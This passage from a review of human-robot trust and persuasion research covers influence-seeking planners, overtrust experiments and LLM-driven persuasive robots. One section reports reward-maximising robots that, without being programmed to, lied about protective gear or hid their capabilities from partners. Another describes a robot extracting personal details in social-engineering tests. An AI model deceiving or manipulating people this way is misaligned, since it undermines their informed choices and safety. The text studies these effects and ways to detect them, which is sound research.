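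Participants also misjudged the robot's goal. Both versions had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but agreement that the robot shared this goal averaged 5.60 on a seven-point scale for the helpful version and 3.45 for the disruptive one. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between versions, so they seem to have been misled without feeling confused. The researchers wrote the disruptive rule themselves, taking the idea from their model, so the experiment shows that the tactic can mislead people, but not that a planner would discover it while working with them.

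### Influence and trust in repeated merging

Influence that works in one encounter may wear off with repetition. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator meet a robot car 36 times. The car's planner was designed to slow them down. People gave way at first, but less often as they learned what the car would do. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) attributes this kind of decline to planners that assume people always respond to the same action in the same way.

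Sagheb and colleagues tried to preserve a robot's influence on people by making the robot harder to predict. Their planner rewarded a drone for keeping people unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. Eleven people crossed its path 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them than a predictable one did, but people gave way partly because they couldn't tell when it would stop.

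In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (July 2026), Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues built a controller that weighs this kind of influence against trust. A robot car repeatedly merges into a human driver's lane. The software estimates how strongly the driver believes that the car will yield, and how much weight the driver currently gives to making progress or staying safe. The estimate of the driver's belief changes slowly over many encounters, while the estimate of the driver's priorities can change within one.

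A dial, β, runs from 0 for pure trust to 1 for pure influence. The planner looks for movements that keep this cost low:

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost.

It also rejects any movement with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is low when the driver is sure. With the weights from the experiments and uncertainty measured in bits, the costs are:

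| Driver's estimate that the car will yield | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |

In the bottom row, a driver who is nearly certain that the car will push in counts as almost as trusting as one who is nearly certain that it will yield. This is because Mun and colleagues model trust as transparent, predictable behaviour rather than as the driver's belief that the car will help them achieve their goals. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* defines trust differently.

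A 2025 paper defines trust as the weight, from 0 to 1, that a driver gives to a robot car's signal. Suppose a driver thinks a merge is 20% likely, and would think it 80% likely if they fully believed the signal. With a weight of 0.5, the driver's estimate becomes 50%. The planning method assumes that this weight is known and stays fixed during the encounter.

Mun and colleagues tested three versions of their controller on 30 people in a driving simulator, with 20 merges for each version. One version was always set to trust and another always to influence. The third could switch between the two settings after a merge. It switched to influence if fewer than three of the last five merges had succeeded or if the driver seemed too confident that the car would yield, and switched back to trust once neither was true. No version used a setting in between.

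| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Trust | Switching | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the car to behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Felt comfortable | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Felt tense or uneasy | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Drivers took advantage of the trust version and gave way less as the merges went on. The switching version made people yield about as well as the influence version, and they trusted it significantly more. But its median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale, and people felt as uneasy with it as with the influence version. They found it harder to anticipate than the trust version (median 4 compared with 6). The switching version later ran on a real electric vehicle, where it consistently got a human driver to yield over ten merges.

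A car that merges firmly and predictably might avoid this trade-off. Mun and colleagues simulated one and found that it influenced drivers no more than the trust version did. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when certain, so the result largely follows from that assumption. An experiment with real drivers would be a better test.

### Manipulation that nobody programmed

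Guo and colleagues' robot lied about protective gear, and Losey and Sadigh's robot hid how easily it could carry plates. Their designers had written no rule telling them to do so. Both robots found these behaviours by searching for the highest reward, given an assumption about how people would respond. A designer can therefore build a manipulative robot without intending to, and may not find out by checking the code for an instruction to deceive.

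Giving the robot the same objective as the user does not prevent this. The robot that lied about protective gear was trying to keep its partner safe and save the team time. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, showed that a planner may also withhold information from a partner who earns the same reward. In one of their experiments, 13 people built towers with a robot arm without knowing whether it could lift all the blocks or only the small ones. The team gained 0.5 points when the person and the robot chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they chose different ones, while a taller block added only 0.1.

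A mismatch therefore lowered the score by as much as ten taller blocks could raise it. In such a short task, the robot's best policy was to choose the same blocks whatever it could lift, which hid its ability. Participants identified this robot's type 48% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 75% for a robot that revealed its ability. They still scored higher with the robot that hid its ability, and showed no clear preference between the two. Withholding information is milder than lying, but these participants would not have known what to expect from the robot in a later task that depended on its strength.

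Designers can look for such behaviour by running a planner with several models of the user before anyone works with the robot. In the protective gear mission, replacing the reverse psychology model with the disuse model removed the false advice, although the objective stayed the same. Designers can also forbid the planner from giving false advice at any site, as BAIT forbids merges that are too risky. The bonus for gaining trust did not stop the robot from lying at the last site, because a large enough gain from lying can outweigh a bonus.

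## Experiments in which people followed faulty or unknown robots

The planners described so far are mostly built on the assumption that people are more likely to go along with a robot they trust. But in several experiments, people went along with a robot that had just made obvious mistakes, or one they knew nothing about. Researchers usually call this overtrust, although people can also comply for the other reasons mentioned in the first section.

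### Following a guide robot in a fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged fire. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Each of the 26 participants first followed it to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

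While participants were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its bad navigation made people less willing to follow it. A larger sample might also have included some refusals. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had navigated badly, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 people who saw the bad navigation would follow it (0.8^13).

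The researchers also tested more serious failures. The institute reports 42 volunteers in total, which leaves only 16 for all these extra conditions combined. Some people followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. In another condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors like this during the emergency. Even then, most did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions. Others may have been waiting for help, so not everyone who stayed should be counted as following the robot.

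The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure, and that people were more likely to trust it under time pressure. In their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Participants may also have thought that a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting room and still know where the fire exit was. Some may not have realised they had a choice. Only a third of participants noticed the doorway they had entered by, according to *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022).

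### Letting a robot through a door

People who did not know they were in an experiment were more cautious, at least when they were alone and the robot had no obvious purpose. In *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in or out. Signs at the doors warned residents against letting others follow them in, and less than a week earlier an email had warned students about thieves who got in this way. The researchers spoke to people only after they had responded to the robot. The results cover 108 people in 72 encounters.

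| What the robot asked for | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter the building | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, posing as a food delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

For the disguise, the robot carried a box of cookies in a clear case with the name of a made-up company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. Both the disguise and being in a group made people significantly more likely to help the robot enter. Individuals helped it leave more often than they helped it enter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show that they were equally willing to do both.

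The disguise may have worked because it gave the robot an apparent purpose. Many people who met the plain robot outside called the situation weird and said they couldn't tell what it was there to do, but almost everyone who met the disguised robot thought it was delivering cookies.

Washburn and colleagues found a similar pattern in a university library. Students agreed to follow a robot and deliver its packages where it stopped. One stop was outside a common room that might have been off-limits. With unlabeled packages, 2 of 11 individuals and both groups went in; with labeled ones, 5 of 7 individuals and all five groups did. A label, like a box of cookies, suggests that somebody sent the robot and somebody else expects the delivery. The samples were small, and the researchers tested the two kinds of package in different weeks.

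The library experiment also tested a riskier action, opening an emergency exit. The robot stopped in front of the door, beeped and waited for a minute, but never asked anyone to open it, and nobody did. In a separate test, people did not understand that a robot needed a door opened until it said so. The 2022 library result therefore neither confirms nor overturns the finding from the staged fire.

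In another version, the robot nudged the emergency exit, and all three participants thought it was malfunctioning. None of them opened the door. Washburn and colleagues conclude that a visible fault can deter people from trusting a robot. However, nobody had opened the door for the working robot either, so the fault cannot explain why the participants left it shut.

In the dormitory experiment, people mentioned in 15 of the 72 encounters that the robot might be a bomb, either at the time or in the interview afterwards. They helped it in 13 of these encounters (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups), compared with 29 of the other 57. This difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for groups (p = 0.078). The interviews may also have exaggerated the difference. According to the paper, the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people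 who had refused why they refused, and the question about concerns is more likely to prompt someone to mention a bomb.

Some of these people may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about concerns. But if any suspected one and still opened the door, their behaviour is hard to describe as trust. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. Someone who suspects a bomb does not hold that belief. The researchers suggest that these people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, since the dormitories had security guards and other staff.

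### Odd requests, personal questions and a gamble

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a home robot received them. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

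The robot then asked people to do four unusual things: throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look for a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and trustworthy than the one that worked properly, but were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness differed significantly depending on whether they could undo the action. Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 people poured the juice.

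The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the faults. If the two groups were equal in size, even a difference of 16 out of 20 versus 11 out of 20 on the juice task would not have been statistically significant.

In a second paper on the experiment, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the researchers sorted people's explanations for what they had done. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had simply followed instructions, eight mentioned being in an experiment, and six expressed regret. One participant expected the robot's programmers to have made sure it did the right thing. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

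The participants also had little to lose, because the letters and the plant belonged to someone else and the visit was a pretence. By the threshold rule, they needed very little trust to go along with the robot.

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that worked well but tried to exploit people's trust. They modelled the experiment on social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people into giving away information or acting against their interests. Sixty-one people met iCub, a child-sized humanoid, which began by asking them personal questions about their date of birth, employer, siblings and pets, details that websites often use to reset passwords. About 92% answered every question.

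Participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50, and the robot gave accurate hints when they asked. The robot offered the 37 who found all five a chance to double the prize by finding one more egg, but they would lose it all if they failed. The robot encouraged them to try. All 37 did, and 16 won.

At that success rate, the gamble paid €6.49 on average, about €1 less than keeping the prize. Participants could not know these odds, and some were excited to keep playing. About 62% said the robot had influenced their decision. But the experiment had no group that got the same offer without the robot's encouragement, so it cannot show how many would have gambled anyway.

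The answers to the personal questions are also weaker evidence of trust in a robot than they seem, because participants did not find the questions very intrusive (2.4 on a seven-point scale), said they would have told a person the same things (6.6 out of 7), and had signed a consent form with a promise of confidentiality. However, their trust in the robot's benevolence rose during the session, and a few said they felt more open with a machine because it had no hidden motives.

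This openness could still be dangerous if someone else controls the robot. *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, by Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, explores the possibility of attackers taking over robots. The news site Verdict reports an experiment by researchers including Tony Belpaeme, who co-wrote that paper, in which a robot obtained sensitive personal details from all but one participant, at about one a minute.

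### Trust in the deployer

One participant in the treasure hunt said the robot behaved ethically "because someone ethical programmed it". People who think this way may follow a robot because they trust whoever is behind it, whatever they think of the robot. In *The Social Triad Model*, Cameron, Collins and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should study trust among the user, the robot and the deployer. They define the deployer as whoever the user believes is responsible for the robot.

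Their main evidence comes from trying to run the same study in three places. In each, participants would guide a robot arm to pick bolts out of narrow tubes. University volunteers raised few concerns. At a manufacturing firm, workers feared that managers would use poor results to decide whom to lay off. They agreed to take part after the researchers involved them in workshops and promised the firm would see only combined results. At a unionised aerospace firm, which was in a dispute over automation, the study never started.

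The robot and the task were the same at each workplace, so neither explains why people's willingness differed. But the workplaces also differed in their experience with automation and in how they had involved workers, and the researchers did not measure trust in the deployer. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs formal testing. Still, if distrust of an employer can keep people away from a robot, trust in a university could plausibly lead people to follow a faulty one.

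This explanation overlaps with trust in the robot's goodwill, which the first section traced to designers and deployers. It is a more direct alternative to the idea that people followed the robot because they thought it was competent. It also works only if people think about who is behind the robot, and they may not always do so. In a workshop that Cameron and colleagues describe, 11 people imagined care robots, including ones that would keep users' secrets. They didn't mention the danger that a manager might exploit those secrets until the researchers asked them to turn their stories around.

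An experiment could separate trust in the robot from trust in its deployer by varying the robot's record and the deployer independently. Cameron and colleagues suggest introducing an emergency robot as belonging to either the National Health Service or the police, which people in Britain trust less. Researchers could also show half of each group the robot navigating badly. If the deployer's name changes how many people follow the robot but the bad navigation does not, trust in the deployer is the better explanation.

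### Other explanations and how to test them

Participants may also assume that the experimenter will keep them safe. Salem and colleagues point out that ethics boards are unlikely to approve a truly risky experiment, and that people may feel safe because they know a university is running it. This could explain why people complied in the house, the treasure hunt and perhaps the staged fire. It doesn't explain why people let a robot into the dormitory, because they didn't know they were in a study.

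Curiosity motivated one participant in the dormitory, who said she had helped the delivery robot only to get a video for Snapchat. In the house experiment, some people said they had been so absorbed by the novelty that they would have done anything the robot asked.

Others may have let the robot in out of politeness, as Booth and colleagues suggest that refusing could feel rude. They also cite a US report from around 2000, in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Since people also let other people through secure doors, letting a robot in need not involve any particular belief about robots. Volunteers may also feel pressure to be consistent because they have already agreed to take part. Washburn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had first answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to let a survey team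 into their homes.

The table gives a test for each of these explanations, and for two that could apply to the staged fire.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter keeps people safe | Tell only some participants that researchers have checked every request, and put part of everyone's payment at risk | Fewer people comply without the assurance |
| Curiosity | Have the robot make similar requests over several weeks | Compliance falls while trust stays the same |
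| Politeness | Put the same request on a note attached to a silent robot | Fewer people comply with the note |
| Time pressure | Stage the same evacuation with and without a deadline | Bad navigation reduces compliance only when there is no deadline |
| Not noticing an alternative | Point out both exits before the alarm | More people ignore the robot and leave by the familiar exit |

These tests work best if researchers also vary how well the robot performs. Otherwise they may find that politeness matters without learning whether trust in the robot also matters.

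### Whether compliance is evidence of trust

Compliance is good evidence of trust only if people who don't trust the robot usually refuse. Suppose half the participants trust a robot, and 95% of them comply. If 80% of the others also comply, perhaps because refusing is awkward, about 54% of those who comply trust the robot, barely more than the 50% of all participants who do. If only 20% of the others comply, the share is about 83%.

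The house experiment looks more like the first case, because the faults lowered people's trust ratings without a detectable effect on compliance. The dormitory results are mixed. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (*r* = 0.38), which suggests that trust had some influence. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and may have adjusted them to match what they had just done. The delivery disguise raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%, yet average trust among individuals was almost the same with the disguise (3.06 out of 5) as without it (3.10). The question was about autonomous systems in general, so the ratings may not reflect a change in trust in this particular robot.

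Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence that people trust a robot. It would be stronger evidence if people had something to lose, could easily refuse, and complied less often after seeing the robot fail. None of the four main experiments met all three conditions.

A robot gets into a dormitory whether someone opens the door out of trust or politeness, but the reason matters for prevention. Warning people about a robot's limits might help those who overestimate it, but it would not stop someone who wants a video of the robot, or who already suspects a bomb and expects a guard to deal with it. Harvard SEAS's *In automaton we trust* reports that only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. The robot repeated its request, and that person's group let it in. An easy way to check whether a robot is allowed inside would protect residents better.

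## How a single robot persuades

The dormitory experiment suggested that politeness or curiosity can be enough to get people to do what a robot asks. Designers can also make a request more effective by changing how the robot moves, what it says and how it responds to the user. The experiments below mostly measure how often people agree, or how much they do, when they could easily refuse.

### Arguments and cues

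Much of this research draws on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain persuasion between people. It describes two routes to persuasion. People with the motivation and ability to think carefully about the arguments take the central route. Otherwise, they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) note that changes made through the peripheral route tend to be more temporary.

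A patient choosing between two operations will probably examine the reasons for each, but one deciding whether to do ten more arm exercises has less to think about, so a robot's friendliness may be enough to persuade them. Other theories separate the routes less sharply. In the Heuristic-Systematic Model, people can use arguments and cues at the same time, and in the Unimodel, they weigh both as evidence in the same way.

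| What the robot uses | How it may change a choice |
|---|---|
| Gaze, gesture, distance and touch | The user pays attention and feels personally addressed |
| Wording and emotional appeal | The user finds the reasons convincing or responds to the feeling expressed |
| Expertise | The user assumes that the advice is sound |
| Goodwill and similarity | The user likes the robot or feels that it is on their side |
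| Praise and blame | The user wants approval or wants to avoid disapproval |
| Height and posture | The user feels at ease or under pressure |

### Goodwill, similarity and expertise

*Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) compared three of these cues. Pepper, a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, asked people to keep turning their wrist, an exercise for tennis elbow. Participants could stop at any time, and the robot ended the session after 30 turns. Before the exercise, the robot asked each person three questions, and this conversation differed between four groups.

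| Conversation before the exercise | People | Average wrist turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: facts about the robot, local transport and the weather | 22 | 15.1 |
| Expertise: said physiotherapists had programmed it and gave facts about tennis elbow | 20 | 19.5 |
| Goodwill: asked how people felt and responded with sympathy | 28 | 24.9 |
| Similarity: claimed to share each person's exercise preferences | 20 | 25.3 |

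Goodwill and similarity each led to about 65% more turns than the neutral conversation, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The limit of 30 turns may have hidden a larger effect. The gain from expertise was not significant, but the expertise group did not differ significantly from the goodwill and similarity groups either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that expertise fails to persuade. Participants had rated the robot's expertise at 4.02 out of 5 before the session, which left little room to raise the rating.

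The neutral conversation was a weak comparison because, unlike the other three, it had nothing to do with exercise. Some of the gain may have come from getting people to think about exercising. But the expertise conversation did this too, and its gain was less than half as large, so the topic alone probably doesn't explain the results.

Ratings of the robot's credibility and likeability did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither predicted how many turns people did. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because answers to the items on goodwill had an internal consistency of about zero. People who said the robot cared about them were no more likely to call it understanding. About half of those who saw the goodwill or similarity behaviour judged it not very genuine or not genuine at all. One participant knew that "somebody else programmed it to be genuine" but still found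 it genuine, because the programmer seemed to want people to feel cared about. This resembles the trust in a robot's deployer discussed in the previous section.

### Gaze, gesture and touch

Nonverbal cues can also change people's behaviour without improving their opinion of a robot. In an experiment by Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), a robot suggested how people should rank a list of items. People followed more of its suggestions when it used nonverbal cues, and bodily cues such as gaze, gestures and standing closer were more effective than vocal ones. Winkle and colleagues point out that the cues did not significantly change how people rated the robot, although those who rated it more highly complied more.

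In an experiment with a storytelling robot, the robot's gaze and gestures made people agree more with a persuasive story but did not change their view of the robot. In another experiment, a robot asked people to do a monotonous computer task. Those whose hand it had stroked kept going longer, but how long they worked was unrelated to how much they trusted the robot or how friendly they found it.

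A robot's gaze may persuade people partly by showing them that the request is meant for them. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) cites a donation experiment in which people complied more with a robot that used socially appropriate gaze and facial expressions than with one that did not respond to its surroundings. The moral pressure that some people feel under a robot's gaze, mentioned earlier, could also increase compliance.

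### Wording and emotional appeal

Saunderson and Nejat (2019) compared ten ways of wording a request. Two robots gave competing advice to 200 people who were guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. Emotional and logical appeals showed the most promise. The paper's title includes an emotional one, "It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess". Participants had little to lose by following a robot's advice, since they had no strong reason to prefer their own number.

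An emotional expression can also carry information. Faber and colleagues describe a study in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it showed nervousness and fear. Participants may have sympathized with the robot, but they may also have taken its fear as a sign of danger. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the robot show the same fear about something that posed no danger to the participant.

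### Robot gender and donations

*Persuasive Robotics* (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009), an MIT Media Lab study, tested whether a humanoid robot's apparent gender affected donations. Visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston talked to the robot, heard its appeal and decided whether to give it money. Men were more likely to donate to the female robot, while women showed little preference. Both men and women generally gave the robot higher marks for credibility, trust and engagement when its apparent gender differed from their own. For trust and engagement, this tendency was much stronger among men who met the female robot.

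People were also more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand. They may have wanted to look generous, which would require no particular trust in the robot. The researchers also varied how far away people stood. Siegel's thesis on the study, *Persuasive Robotics*, lists this distance, touch and the robot's apparent autonomy among the factors that influenced the interaction.

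Later research suggests that the effect of gender depends on the customer. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* reports that a service robot's gender mainly affected customers with a low sense of power, where the concern was the influence of a "male" robot. A second study, with 156 students, tested whether changing the face on a tablet mounted on the robot could reduce this influence. The two lines of work do not identify one gender that persuades everyone best.

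### A short robot and a tall one

Faber and colleagues found that a robotic service table got less help when it was taller, even though tall people tend to seem more persuasive and authoritative. Each of 44 students finished a computer task and heard that the experiment was over. While the researcher was out of the room, the table rolled in under remote control with a tablet inviting the student to answer 300 questions. The student could stop after every 25 questions.

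| | Short robot (95 cm) | Tall robot (132 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Students who picked up the tablet | 17 of 22 | 15 of 22 |
| Average number of questions answered | 132.9 | 80.6 |
| Average discomfort, 1 to 9 | 1.87 | 2.74 |

Height made little difference to whether students picked up the tablet, so the short robot's advantage was mainly that students continued for longer. Faber and colleagues suggest that people helped more because they found the short robot more pleasant, and the discomfort ratings are consistent with this. Students gave a wish to help, curiosity or lack of time as reasons for their answers, and did not mention height.

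The evidence is borderline. The paper reports the effect on questions answered as significant at *p* = 0.05, but its test statistic (*F* = 4.00 with 1 and 40 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.052. The students also sat in armchairs, and a 132-centimetre table may loom more over someone seated than over someone standing.

Height can work differently when a robot represents a person. Faber and colleagues cite an experiment with telepresence robots, which show a remote operator on a screen. The operator had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. A short robot may help with a friendly request but not when someone needs to take charge.

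### Praise and blame

A robot can also persuade people by responding to what they have just done. In experiments published in 2009 and 2014, Ham and Midden had people choose settings on a simulated washing machine while a robot reacted to their energy use. Social feedback, such as a smile or the word "bad", reduced energy use more than factual feedback did, and negative feedback had a stronger effect than positive feedback. This may be partly because the researchers were measuring change, and praise encourages people to carry on as they are.

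Designers of health robots rarely use blame. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged healthy habits such as exercising, eating well and taking medicine. Robots praised people in 20 of the studies and gave negative motivational feedback in two. In one, the robot asked "Can you even make it?" and in the other it scolded people with lines such as "That was a bad one". One of the studies suggests that negative encouragement can motivate people, but the review warns that repeated use may leave them feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised.

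### Reactance

Blame and insistent advice can also provoke reactance. People may become annoyed, silently argue against the advice, and refuse or do the opposite to show that the choice is still theirs. The same reminder to drink water may be welcome once but feel controlling the fifth time.

Making a robot more expressive can increase reactance. Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) compared a robot that spoke and blinked with one that also moved its head, changed its facial expression and put emotion into its voice. The more expressive robot provoked more reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task. People may resent pressure from a robot that behaves like a person but ignore it from one that seems like a machine.

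In a later experiment by the same group, the robot copied the person's head movements and praised them at suitable moments. People liked it more and showed less reactance than when its head movements and praise came at random, but they did not comply more. Responsive cues may help by making the robot seem to listen, while expressive cues unrelated to what the user does may only add to the pressure. This explanation is tentative because it compares separate experiments.

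A robot that provokes reactance can get good results in a single session and poor ones later. Suppose a forceful exercise robot gets 70% of its current users to exercise on any given day but loses 10% of its users each week, while a gentler robot gets 55% to exercise and loses 2% a week. A one-day experiment would favour the forceful robot. After three weeks, however, the gentler robot gets slightly more of its original users to exercise (52% compared with 51%), and after ten weeks it gets 45% and the forceful one 24%. In their health review, Xu and colleagues recommend measuring reactance as well as compliance.

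### Robots that argue with a language model

The robots described so far followed scripts, sometimes with an operator choosing the lines. With a large language model, a robot can answer an unexpected objection, ask why someone disagrees and adapt its argument to what they say. But researchers lose some control, because two participants in the same experimental group may hear different arguments.

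*Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 12 people and a Pepper robot that used GPT-4 Turbo. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs between three fictional charities, then 20 school lessons between five subjects, then 400 grams of food between five kinds of ingredient. After each choice, the robot argued for whichever option had received the least, and the participant could question it before choosing again.

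The design adapts an earlier one by Ghazali and colleagues, in which a hidden operator controlled the robot and people chose one of three charities to receive €1. Having people divide an amount instead lets researchers measure how much they change their decisions.

| Task, in the order people did it | Attempts that led people to comply |
|---|---|
| Charity donations | 6 of 12 |
| School lessons | 7 of 12 |
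| Meal | 9 of 12 |
| All three | 22 of 36 |

On average, people increased the amount they gave to the robot's preferred option by 32%. The requests were modest. When the robot named an amount in the charity task, it always asked for 10 francs more. Participants were also dividing imaginary resources, so they had little to lose by agreeing. Questionnaires before and after the session showed no sign of change in their broader attitudes.

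Overall, people complied in 61% of the 36 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the plausible range would be about 45% to 77%, but it is probably wider because each person contributed three. The pilot had no control group that reconsidered its choices without hearing the robot's argument, so some people might have changed their answers just because they had a second chance.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and compliance rose with each one. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that the topic influenced compliance, since people found the advice on meals more useful. But people may instead have become more comfortable with the robot. Two of them said they found the first conversation unnatural.

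In the transcripts, the robot usually gave a short, general reason and a specific suggestion, and explained further only when asked. It complimented people whether or not they agreed with it, so its praise, unlike the feedback in Ham and Midden's experiments, did not depend on their choices. It was instructed to persist, and it kept trying to persuade one person after two clear refusals, but it made no further attempt with two others.

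In the pilot, speech recognition made errors in 39% of what people said, though the robot's reply still made sense in most of these cases. Pauses of about three seconds bothered people more. Vonschallen and colleagues have since built a version that responds in under a second and lets people interrupt it.

One participant called the robot unpersuasive but followed all three of its suggestions, another case in which ratings and behaviour came apart.

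### What knowledge of the user adds

The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, which Vonschallen and colleagues propose, explains a generative robot's persuasiveness by what information it has. The model distinguishes three kinds:

- self-knowledge, such as the role and personality the robot should adopt
- user-knowledge, such as the person's age, preferences and earlier conversations
- context-knowledge, such as the details of an exercise plan or the time of a therapy session.

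This information shapes what the robot says and how it says it, which affects what users think of the robot and its message, and in turn whether they comply. Designers can decide what information to give a language model, even though they can't predict every sentence it will produce.

A screen-based experiment tested a simplified version of the model. For Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, in *Knowledge is power?*, published in June 2026, 113 people typed messages to an agent that looked like Pepper and gestured in video clips. It used GPT-4o-mini and gave advice on fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers measured persuasion as

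(final amount − initial amount) / (maximum amount − initial amount).

Someone who first gives cardio training one of six hours and then raises this to five has added four of the five hours they could have added, or 80%.

The agent's knowledge of the user and the context appeared to make it more persuasive, mainly by improving people's view of the agent, which in turn improved their view of its messages. The agent's knowledge of itself had no significant effect, and the paper describes the results as partial support for the model. The evidence for the role of people's attitudes is weaker, because the researchers randomly varied the agent's knowledge but not those attitudes. A good argument might improve someone's view of the agent, rather than the reverse.

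In a sample of the conversations, 48% of messages contained a personalised argument when the agent had information about the user, compared with 18% when it did not. This information included the user's age and other background details, their tendency to conform, their interest in the topics and transcripts of their previous conversations. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered, and remembering the earlier conversations might have been enough on its own. The agent was told to use the personal information only implicitly, so that it would not seem intrusive.

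Knowledge of the context made the agent's advice more specific and accurate. Without it, the agent sometimes invented details, such as a smoothie that was not on the menu or growth forecasts for fictional companies. A user who can't check such details may find invented ones as convincing as real ones. Researchers should therefore measure whether advice is true as well as whether people follow it.

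*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat different results from observers. Twenty-seven people read dialogues in which ChatGPT-3.5, playing a robot, urged a fictional patient to attend physiotherapy, and rated whether each message would have convinced them. Instructing the model to be assertive and expressive had a medium-sized indirect effect on the ratings, while giving it the patient's age and former job had a small one. Giving it the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy had no significant effect, perhaps because the model already had information about the benefits.

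Messages that seemed more assertive to observers also seemed much more persuasive. But one of the four items used to measure assertiveness was how motivating the message was, which is close to how persuasive it was, so the scale itself may account for part of the link. The observers also had no reason to feel reactance, since the robot was pressuring someone else.

The dialogues also show that persistence can be risky. The robot always stopped urging patients to attend when they mentioned flu, but when they mentioned knee pain, it usually suggested that an adjusted session might help, although it had no information that this was true for the particular patient.

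### Text chatbots and physical robots

The evidence that language models can persuade people comes mostly from text. Vonschallen and colleagues cite research in which language models changed people's opinions more successfully than human debaters did, and in which people found a model's messages more convincing than official ones from public agencies. They also cite experiments in which messages had more influence when they were tailored to people's personality or political views.

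These results show that a language model can write persuasive arguments, but not how well a robot would deliver them. The earlier evidence on physical presence suggests that a robot in the room may be harder to refuse than a chatbot. But it may also mishear people, respond slowly or make a gesture that doesn't fit, and listeners can't go back over a long argument as they could in text. For physical robots, the pilot with 12 people shows little more than that such conversations can work.

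A direct test would give three groups of people advice from the same language model, with the same instructions and knowledge, as text on a screen, speech from a loudspeaker or speech from a robot. A fourth group would reconsider their choices without advice. If the robot changed more choices than the loudspeaker, its body and gestures would be the likely reason. The models used in these experiments are now well out of date, and newer ones may argue better. But Vonschallen and colleagues cite evidence that making a model larger brings sharply diminishing gains in persuasiveness.

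### The size and duration of the effects

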